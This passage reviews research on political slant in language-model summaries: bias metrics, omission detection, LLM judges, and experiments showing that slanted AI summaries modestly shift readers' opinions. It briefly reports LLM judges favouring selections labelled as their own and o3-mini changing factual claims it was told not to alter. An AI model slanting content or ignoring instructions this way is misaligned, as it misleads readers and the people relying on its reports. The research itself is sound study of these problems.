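| Model | Coverage | BiasRatio | Left bias | Centre bias | Right bias |
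|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.476 | 0.076 | 0.552 | 0.565 | 0.596 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.565 | 0.102 | 0.602 | 0.603 | 0.612 |
| TxGemma 9B | 0.542 | 0.108 | 0.487 | 0.485 | 0.512 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.546 | 0.109 | 0.565 | 0.524 | 0.542 |

The models reproduced between 49% and 61% of the biased facts in their sources and between 48% and 57% of the other facts. A biased fact was therefore about as likely to appear in an answer as a neutral one, and the answers inherited bias from the sources.

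Lai and colleagues' conclusion that the models selectively amplify bias from certain sides is stronger than their error estimates support. All four models reproduced right-leaning biased facts more often than centre ones, by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval for each model's gap includes zero. The intervals for left, centre and right also overlap within every model. When DeepSeek answered 100 of the questions again, its right-minus-centre gap went from +11 points to −10 in one run and −6 in another. Several newer models, including Qwen3 32B, reproduced the centre's biased facts most often.

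### An attempt to remove the bias

Lai and colleagues also tried four ways of reducing bias. Two were short additions to the prompt and had modest effects. The most drastic was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the better one, here the less biased one. On a subset of 500 questions, it cut BiasRatio to a third of its original value for Llama 2 and a quarter for Qwen2. But Coverage fell by 21.9 points for Llama 2 and 33.4 for Qwen2.

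The paper's explanation is that the trained models included far fewer facts, but the per-side figures don't fit this. They rose on all three sides for both models, which suggests that the answers kept at least as many biased facts as before. The share of biased facts could then fall to a third of its earlier level only if the answers contained about three times as many facts in total. The training made the answers less complete, but it is unclear whether it removed any slant.

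### A proposal for viewpoint-conditioned summaries

These measures could be adapted to summaries written for a requested viewpoint, although nobody appears to have tried it. A model would summarize the same three articles for the left, for the right and with no viewpoint, several times each. Coverage would show how much neutral information each viewpoint displaced. For each set of summaries, subtracting the right-side bias figure from the left-side one would give a directional tilt. Subtracting the tilt of the no-viewpoint summaries from the tilt of the left or right summaries would then isolate the effect of the instruction.

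The pool would need two changes. PoliFrameQA treats every shared fact as non-partisan, but a fact that all sides report can still help one of them. If all three outlets reported the 1.4 million lost jobs, a left summary that omitted the figure would score lower on Coverage but show no slant. Annotators should therefore also mark which side the shared facts favour. They should judge one-sided facts by their content rather than their source, because a Fox News article can contain a fact that hurts Republicans.

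Even 1,907 questions might be too few to detect a small effect. The confidence intervals for the gap between right and centre extended about 4.4 points in each direction. In the legal study, switching from prosecutor to defence attorney changed the selection of facts by only one or two points, and a test with intervals that wide could miss a change that small. Comparing summaries of the same articles would improve precision, since differences between the articles would partly cancel out.

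### OmitEHR: importance and coverage as separate questions

Like the legal study, PoliFrameQA gives every fact equal weight. A method from medicine estimates importance separately. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) looked for omissions in language models' summaries of patients' hospital stays. Clinicians have written such summaries for decades, and their choices about what to include are evidence of what they consider important.

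The researchers used 2.9 million sentences of notes from 5,000 admissions. GPT-5 mini labelled each sentence by whether the clinician's summary reflected it, and a smaller model learned to predict these labels. For a new admission, the smaller model ranks all the sentences by importance without using the new summary. A language model then checks which of the top 100 are missing from the summary, and the system reports those as possible omissions.

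Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries, without knowing which system had produced them. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary from OmitEHR, compared with 3.32 from a rival system in which GPT-5 mini judged importance directly. Both clinicians confirmed 28% of OmitEHR's candidates and 7% of the rival's. They rejected OmitEHR's candidates more often for being unimportant than for being already covered, so importance was harder to judge than coverage, even with thousands of past decisions to learn from.

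The clinicians saw only what the systems had flagged, so the study can't show how many important omissions both systems missed. It included no decoys, so nobody knows how readily the clinicians would have accepted a false alarm. All the patients came from one hospital. Short explanations by a language model accompanied the flagged items and may have influenced the clinicians' verdicts.

A test for slanted omission in political summaries has to compare equally important facts, and a learned ranking of importance could identify them. A researcher could sort the facts into bands of similar importance, then compare how many left-favouring and right-favouring facts a summary dropped within each band. But a model that learned its ranking from news roundups would learn their editors' political priorities along with their news judgment. This is less of a problem in medicine, because clinicians broadly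 share the aim of looking after the patient.

### COVERAGE-TRACE: changing the source

Matching methods look for a fact in the summary. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) instead changes the fact in the source and checks whether the summary becomes less likely given the altered source. Suppose we change the 1.4 million lost jobs in the minimum-wage report to 2.3 million. The neutral summary mentions 1.4 million, so it should become less likely. The left summary doesn't mention jobs, so its likelihood should hardly change.

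The method measures likelihood with an open language model, which need not be the one that wrote the summary. The model reads the source *X* and calculates how probable it finds each token (a word or piece of a word) of the fixed summary *S*. Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities gives ℓ(*S* | *X*). With *X*′ as the altered source,

Δ = ℓ(*S* | *X*) − ℓ(*S* | *X*′)

A large Δ suggests that the summary contains the fact, and a Δ near zero suggests that the summary omits it. The full version averages Δ over up to three alterations.

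The test used 80 pairs of meeting summaries that were identical except that one summary in each pair lacked a particular detail. The score (AUROC) is the chance that the method finds stronger signs of omission in a summary without the detail than in one with it, so guessing would score 0.5. Four models scored between 0.764 and 0.825, and the best alternative method, which checks entailment, scored 0.640. Scores fell to about 0.54 when Karkehabadi and colleagues shuffled the alterations so that they no longer matched the detail in question, which shows that the method was responding to the right part of the source.

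The measure was also sensitive to wording, because replacing a word with a synonym can lower the summary's likelihood too. After the researchers subtracted this effect, scores fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. In one example, changing "simple" to "complex" gave the right answer, but changing it to the synonym "straightforward" affected the incomplete summary more than the complete one.

The omissions in the pairs were also unlike those that matter most for slant. In one pair, the incomplete summary said "a large share" of primary schools were doing well instead of "nearly three quarters", which lost precision but kept the point. Twelve of the 80 pairs had construction errors, though removing them barely changed the results.

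COVERAGE-TRACE works only for facts that someone has already chosen. It could replace the matching step, but it can't identify important omissions or show whom they help. Its sensitivity to wording is a serious drawback because a viewpoint instruction usually changes both a summary's wording and which facts it includes.

### Summary length

A longer summary has room for more facts, so coverage rises with length, as it should. But BiasRatio can fall simply because a longer answer contains more other material. On the same 500 PoliFrameQA questions, Llama 2 7B's answers averaged 125 words and had a BiasRatio of 0.079, while Llama 3.1 8B's averaged 64 words and had a BiasRatio of 0.118. Llama 2 looks less biased on this measure, even though it reproduced more of the biased facts from all three sides.

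Tilt shrinks at both extremes. If the left summary of the minimum-wage report had room for only the Bill and Poverty facts, its tilt would be +0.33 instead of +1. If it had room for all eight facts, its tilt would be 0 however much the model favoured the left. Dividing by the number of partisan facts that the summary kept is a partial remedy:

relative tilt = (left-favouring facts kept − right-favouring facts kept) / (all partisan facts kept)

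This measure gives +1 for both the two-fact and the four-fact versions. But a summary with a single partisan fact can score only +1 or −1, so the measure is unstable for very short texts.

Some measures of completeness set a target number of facts. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that no fixed number suits every request, because the right number depends on the question, the level of detail and what the user needs to know. Keeping all the summaries the same length is simpler and works better.

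### Paraphrase

If an automatic matcher misses a paraphrase, it counts a fact as omitted even though the answer included it. In PoliFrameQA, two annotators agreed on 83.5% of their judgments about whether another side's answer contained a fact. The matcher agreed with them on 83.7% of the cases where they agreed with each other. Lai and colleagues did not test it on the harder cases, where the annotators disagreed, so its accuracy on those is unknown.

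Random matching errors make slant look weaker than it is. If a matcher missed 16% of the facts that were present and wrongly found 16% of those that were absent, the left summary's expected tilt would be 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68 instead of 1.

Errors that depend on the viewpoint are worse, because they can distort the measured slant. Suppose a left summary repeats the supporters' facts in the report's own words but rewords the Jobs fact as "1.4 million fewer people would be in work". A matcher that misses the rewording would count that fact as omitted and score the summary as further left than it is. The problem may grow with newer models. Qwen3 32B's answers were about as long as Qwen2 7B's and contained nearly as many facts, but their Coverage was 19 points lower. Lai and colleagues think that newer models paraphrase more and follow the source less closely. Checking a sample of supposed omissions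 by hand, with equal numbers from each side, would show whether the matcher makes more errors on one side.

### The judge's own leaning

The model that labels facts or scores summaries may have a political lean. *PoliticsBench* tested its three judges on a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced response, where positive scores mean left-leaning. The left-leaning response averaged +50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one +15.5.

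If the judges' zero point is wrong, comparing each summary with a default summary removes the error, because it affects both scores equally. The comparison would not correct for a judge that reacts more strongly to one side. The left response scored 35 points away from the balanced one, and the right response scored 78 points away. That difference could reflect such a judge, or the right response may have been more extreme, and three texts are too few to tell. A larger set of control texts that people had judged equally partisan would show which explanation is correct.

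Counting facts should reduce the effect of the judge's political lean, because deciding whether two sentences report the same job losses depends less on politics than deciding whether a summary is fair. The lean could still affect which facts the judge considers biased, important or helpful to one side.

Telling a judge where a summary came from can also influence its scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story requirements that models had selected from a shared pool. This resembles judging which facts a summarizer selected, since the selections carry no writing style. The judges did not favour their own selections when the source was hidden, but they scored a selection higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true.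 A judge told which summary came from the right-wing prompt might be swayed similarly, so researchers should hide the prompt from it.

*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, checked its scores by rescoring the responses with a judge from another company, hiding the countries' names from both judges in a subset, and having two people rate 50 pairs of responses blind. Hiding the names changed the scores only slightly. This check has limited use for a dispute such as the minimum wage, where there are no names to hide and the political content is in the facts themselves.

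The definition of bias in the judge's instructions also affects its ratings. For *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, 354 people and four models rated news articles on a six-point scale, using different definitions of the same kind of bias. Across three definitions of political bias, people's average rating varied by at most 0.19 points, while the models' averages varied by up to 0.37 to 0.76 points, depending on the model. Two studies with the same judge could therefore report different amounts of bias because their prompts define it differently.

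### Which side does a fact favour?

People often disagree about this as well. Zou and colleagues trained six student annotators for two weeks, but their agreement on individual events had a kappa of only 0.32. The students often marked different events in the same sentence, and agreement rose to 0.43 when the researchers compared whole sentences instead. But sometimes two students read the same event in opposite ways, and usually both readings were valid.

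The minimum-wage table lists one such fact, the 17 million workers the bill would directly affect, on the supporters' side, but an opponent might cite it to show how drastically the bill would interfere with wages. If an annotator moved that fact to the opponents' side, the left summary's tilt would fall from +1 to +0.75, the right summary's would rise from −1 to −0.75, and the neutral summary's from 0 to +0.25.

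The neutral summary now appears to lean left, although its text hasn't changed. The three summaries stay in the same order, and the left and right ones are still far apart. Comparisons between summaries can therefore hold even when annotators disagree about which way a single summary leans. A researcher can check this by recalculating the tilts with each annotator's labels separately, and then rely only on differences that have the same direction every time.

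## Whether readers are moved by the slant

Scoring a summary shows which way it leans, but not whether it changes readers' minds. The most direct evidence on that comes from Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They had 1,912 people, chosen to resemble the US population, read short accounts of two historical events. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, which involved 65,000 workers. The other was a campaign that began in 1968, in which the Third World Liberation Front, a coalition of student groups, demanded courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour.

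Each participant read about both events in one of four versions: text from Wikipedia, a default summary by OpenAI's GPT-4o, or a GPT-4o summary with a liberal or a conservative framing. They then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether teachers should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers, who had registered their plan in advance, scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

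| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's *d* | Difference from default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – | −0.10 |
| Default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 | – |
| Liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 | +0.10 |
| Conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.21 |

Cohen's *d* is the difference from Wikipedia divided by the standard deviation of the opinions. All three differences were statistically significant but small. The average opinion would shift by 0.10 points if one reader in ten moved by one point.

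Compared with Wikipedia, the liberal version seems to have moved readers' opinions about twice as far as the conservative one. The ratio reverses when the baseline is the default summary, because the default summaries had already moved opinions about halfway from Wikipedia to the liberal version.

### Readers' own politics

The liberal version made opinions more liberal by a similar amount among liberals (0.21 points), moderates (0.18) and conservatives (0.19). The conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives, moving their opinions 0.17 points to the right. A Bayesian analysis, which can weigh the evidence for no effect as well as for an effect, strongly indicated that the conservative version did not move liberals.

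The liberal version worked on conservatives, so people don't simply resist texts that contradict their politics. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instruction may have conflicted with GPT-4o's own leaning, which is one possible reason why models follow left and right instructions unevenly. If so, the conservative text might have been less persuasive than one by a conservative writer. An experiment with human-written versions could test this.

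The default summary had no significant effect within any of the three groups, possibly because each group was too small. The smallest effect that reached significance in any group was 0.17 points, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.10 in all of them. However, the Bayesian analysis moderately favoured no effect in each group. This is hard to reconcile with a real effect on the whole sample, since any readers who were moved must belong to one of the groups. The evidence that default summaries move readers is therefore weaker than the evidence that liberal ones do.

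### Facts, wording and readability

Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) give more detail in *Generating the Past* about what appears to be the same experiment. To create the slanted versions, they gave GPT-4o political survey questions with typical liberal or conservative answers, then asked it to summarize the event. They mention no source document, so GPT-4o seems to have written from memory. The texts are therefore closer to the encyclopedia articles written under political personas than to summaries of a news report.

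The researchers also tested what readers remembered. They had ChatGPT propose six questions about each event that a reader of any of the four texts could answer, then checked these by hand and kept three. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, writes that the chatbot changed only the framing, tone and emphasis, but choosing questions this way ensured only that the texts shared the facts needed for the quiz. They may have differed in other facts, so the shifts in opinion may come from fact selection, wording or both.

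An experiment with the invented minimum-wage summaries could separate the effect of fact selection from the effect of wording. Each reader would see one summary, either from the original pair, whose left and right versions differ in facts, or from the later pair, whose versions differ only in wording. For each pair, the difference in opinion between readers of the left version and readers of the right version would show how much that kind of slant matters.

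Readability may also explain part of the difference between the default summaries and Wikipedia. The AI texts had shorter sentences and were easier to read, and readers of the default summaries did better on the quiz than readers of Wikipedia (*d* = 0.48). Someone who remembers better why the students protested may sympathize with them more, even if the account has no slant. Readability is a weaker explanation for the gap between the liberal and conservative versions, because GPT-4o wrote both.

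Readers of the slanted versions also scored higher on the quiz than Wikipedia's readers. A person can therefore learn the facts of an event from a slanted summary and still form different opinions, so testing readers' knowledge would not reveal the slant.

### Unfamiliar events and immediate answers

Karell told Dolan that he had thought the experiment might well find no effect. He believes it found one because few people know much about the two events. He thinks summaries of the September 11 attacks or the 2021 Capitol riot would probably have changed nobody's mind. If he is right, a slanted summary of an obscure new bill should move readers more than one about the minimum wage, on which many already have firm views.

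Errors in a summary may mislead even readers who saw the event themselves. In an experiment described in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Kohno, 2026), people watched a video of a car hitting a pedestrian and later read an AI summary of it. Those whose summary contained misleading information remembered the video less accurately than those who read an accurate one. The experiment tested how false details affect memory, not whether slant changes opinions.

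The experiment on opinions also used only one model. In further tests, GPT-4o's default summaries tended to have a liberal framing on a range of similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans. The slant therefore seems less likely to be peculiar to the two chosen events, but these tests do not show how readers would react to the other summaries or to those of newer models.

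Participants gave their opinions straight after reading, so nobody knows how long the shift lasts. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), a press release on the study, Karell describes the effects as modest but says they "could compound" with frequent use. They could if someone relies on one model whose summaries always lean the same way. The effect could also fade between readings, or regular readers could learn to discount the slant. Testing this would require giving people summaries over several weeks and asking for their opinions again later.

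### Do readers notice?

People can often see slant in a model's answers when someone asks them to look for it. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated the answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, they saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies tested, and Democrats perceived one in the models of seven. When the researchers prompted the models to be neutral, people rated the answers as less biased and were more willing to trust them.

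Many of these questions invited an opinion. One model answered a question about the death penalty with a case for abolition. Slant is easier to recognize in an answer like that than in a summary that leaves out one side's case. The raters also knew they were judging slant, whereas someone reading a news summary is usually trying to find out what happened.

Feroz and Kunst tested whether readers notice slanted wording when they see only one version of a text. They used ten opinion headlines and subheadings from the liberal broadcaster MSNBC, chosen because conservatives had trusted them least in a pretest. In the first experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini softened the emotive words. For example, an "attack" on the Civil Rights Act became a "criticism", and a "license" to discriminate became a "permission". Each of 176 Republicans saw some headlines in the original version and others in the softened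 one. They rated the two versions as equally biased, within the margin of error.

Another 100 conservatives saw both versions side by side and rated the softened ones as slightly less biased (59.4 against 63.1 out of 100). Ordinary readers of a summary have no second version to compare it with, which is a practical reason to test for slant against a reference instead of relying on readers' complaints.

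In the second experiment, o3-mini could also rephrase whole sentences. One new headline said that some people viewed the change to civil rights rules as permitting discrimination, where the original had asserted that it did. Conservatives now rated the headlines as less biased and more trustworthy, by about 0.4 points each on seven-point scales. Liberals also trusted the new versions slightly more, although the researchers had feared they might trust them less.

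The headlines that seemed less biased were not necessarily neutral, because the prompt asked for a "conservative communication style" and o3-mini was partly adapting the text to its readers. Conservatives also thought the reframed headlines told more of the whole story, although the prompt had forbidden the model to add facts, so how complete a summary seems to readers is a poor guide to what it omits. However, the model may not have followed its instructions strictly. Other conservatives who compared the original and reframed headlines said in 38% of their judgments that a factual claim had been added, removed or changed.

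### Simulated readers and LLM judges

Feroz and Kunst also had o3-mini simulate each participant, using that person's age, sex, race and attitudes, and rate the same headlines. The table shows how much the rewriting changed conservatives' ratings, in points on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Softer words: people | Softer words: simulated | Reframing: people | Reframing: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
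| Biased against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.38 | −0.96 |
| Trustworthy | +0.05 | +0.27 | +0.41 | +0.50 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | +0.25 | +0.19 | +0.48 |
| Open to its perspective | +0.04 | +0.29 | +0.32 | +0.53 |

The word swaps caused no statistically significant change in people's ratings, but the simulated readers changed all four of theirs. Five other OpenAI models also predicted effects from the word swaps that did not occur. For reframing, the models correctly predicted an improvement but overestimated the fall in perceived bias. Newer models were no better, and GPT-5 made the largest overestimates on three of the four ratings.

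The simulations were also wrong about what influenced people's reactions. Real readers trusted a headline much more if they had recently seen its topic in the news, but this hardly affected simulated readers. All six models predicted that reframing would raise trust most among people who identified strongly with their political side. Among real readers, strength of identification made no detectable difference, and people who distrusted the media responded most.

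The paper's title says that models overestimate their own effectiveness, but the models were predicting how readers would react to headlines that only o3-mini had rewritten. The other five models also overestimated the effect of its edits, so a preference for their own writing can't be the whole explanation. The models seem to overestimate how much wording matters to readers.

If the LLM judge in a study is similarly sensitive to wording, it could report that a tool has made summaries much less slanted when readers would notice no change. The size of the error may not carry over, because predicting how a conservative will react is a different task from labelling a text left or right. Counting facts should reduce the effects of both a judge's sensitivity to wording and its political lean.

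### Warning readers about bias

Readers who wouldn't notice slant might still resist it if warned. The best evidence comes from conversations, not summaries. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which was told to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

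Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen, and another read that AI models can have biases that companies try to correct. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The warning for one of these groups also linked OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, to that party and showed him with one of its politicians.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder party warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. Without a warning, 34.4% of people completely abandoned the belief, compared with 22.1% after the stronger warning. There was no comparison group without a conversation, so some of the 1.20-point fall may have come from asking the same question twice. If so, the warnings reduced the real persuasion by more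 than 23% and 28%.

Both party warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the general notice did. A standard disclaimer that AI can be biased may therefore be less effective than a warning that names a side. Labelling a text as AI-generated may have even less effect. Karell and colleagues told half of their participants who or what had written the historical texts, and this made no significant difference to how much people remembered from the AI summaries. But the labels did not mention slant, and this result concerns memory rather than persuasion.

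The stronger warning made people write more and argue more with ChatGPT. People reading a summary can't argue with it, so a warning might affect them less. It might also affect them more, because the model can't answer their objections.

Warnings reduce the influence of accurate information as well as slanted information. In this experiment, they made a model that defended the mainstream view in economics less able to correct mistaken beliefs. A warning on every news summary could similarly make readers distrust the even-handed ones.

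The experiment also tested only warnings of bias against the reader's own party. Someone who asks for a conservative summary is likely to be a conservative, and the conservative version of the historical texts clearly moved only conservatives. No published experiment appears to have tested whether telling them that a summary favours their own side makes them more careful or makes them trust it more.
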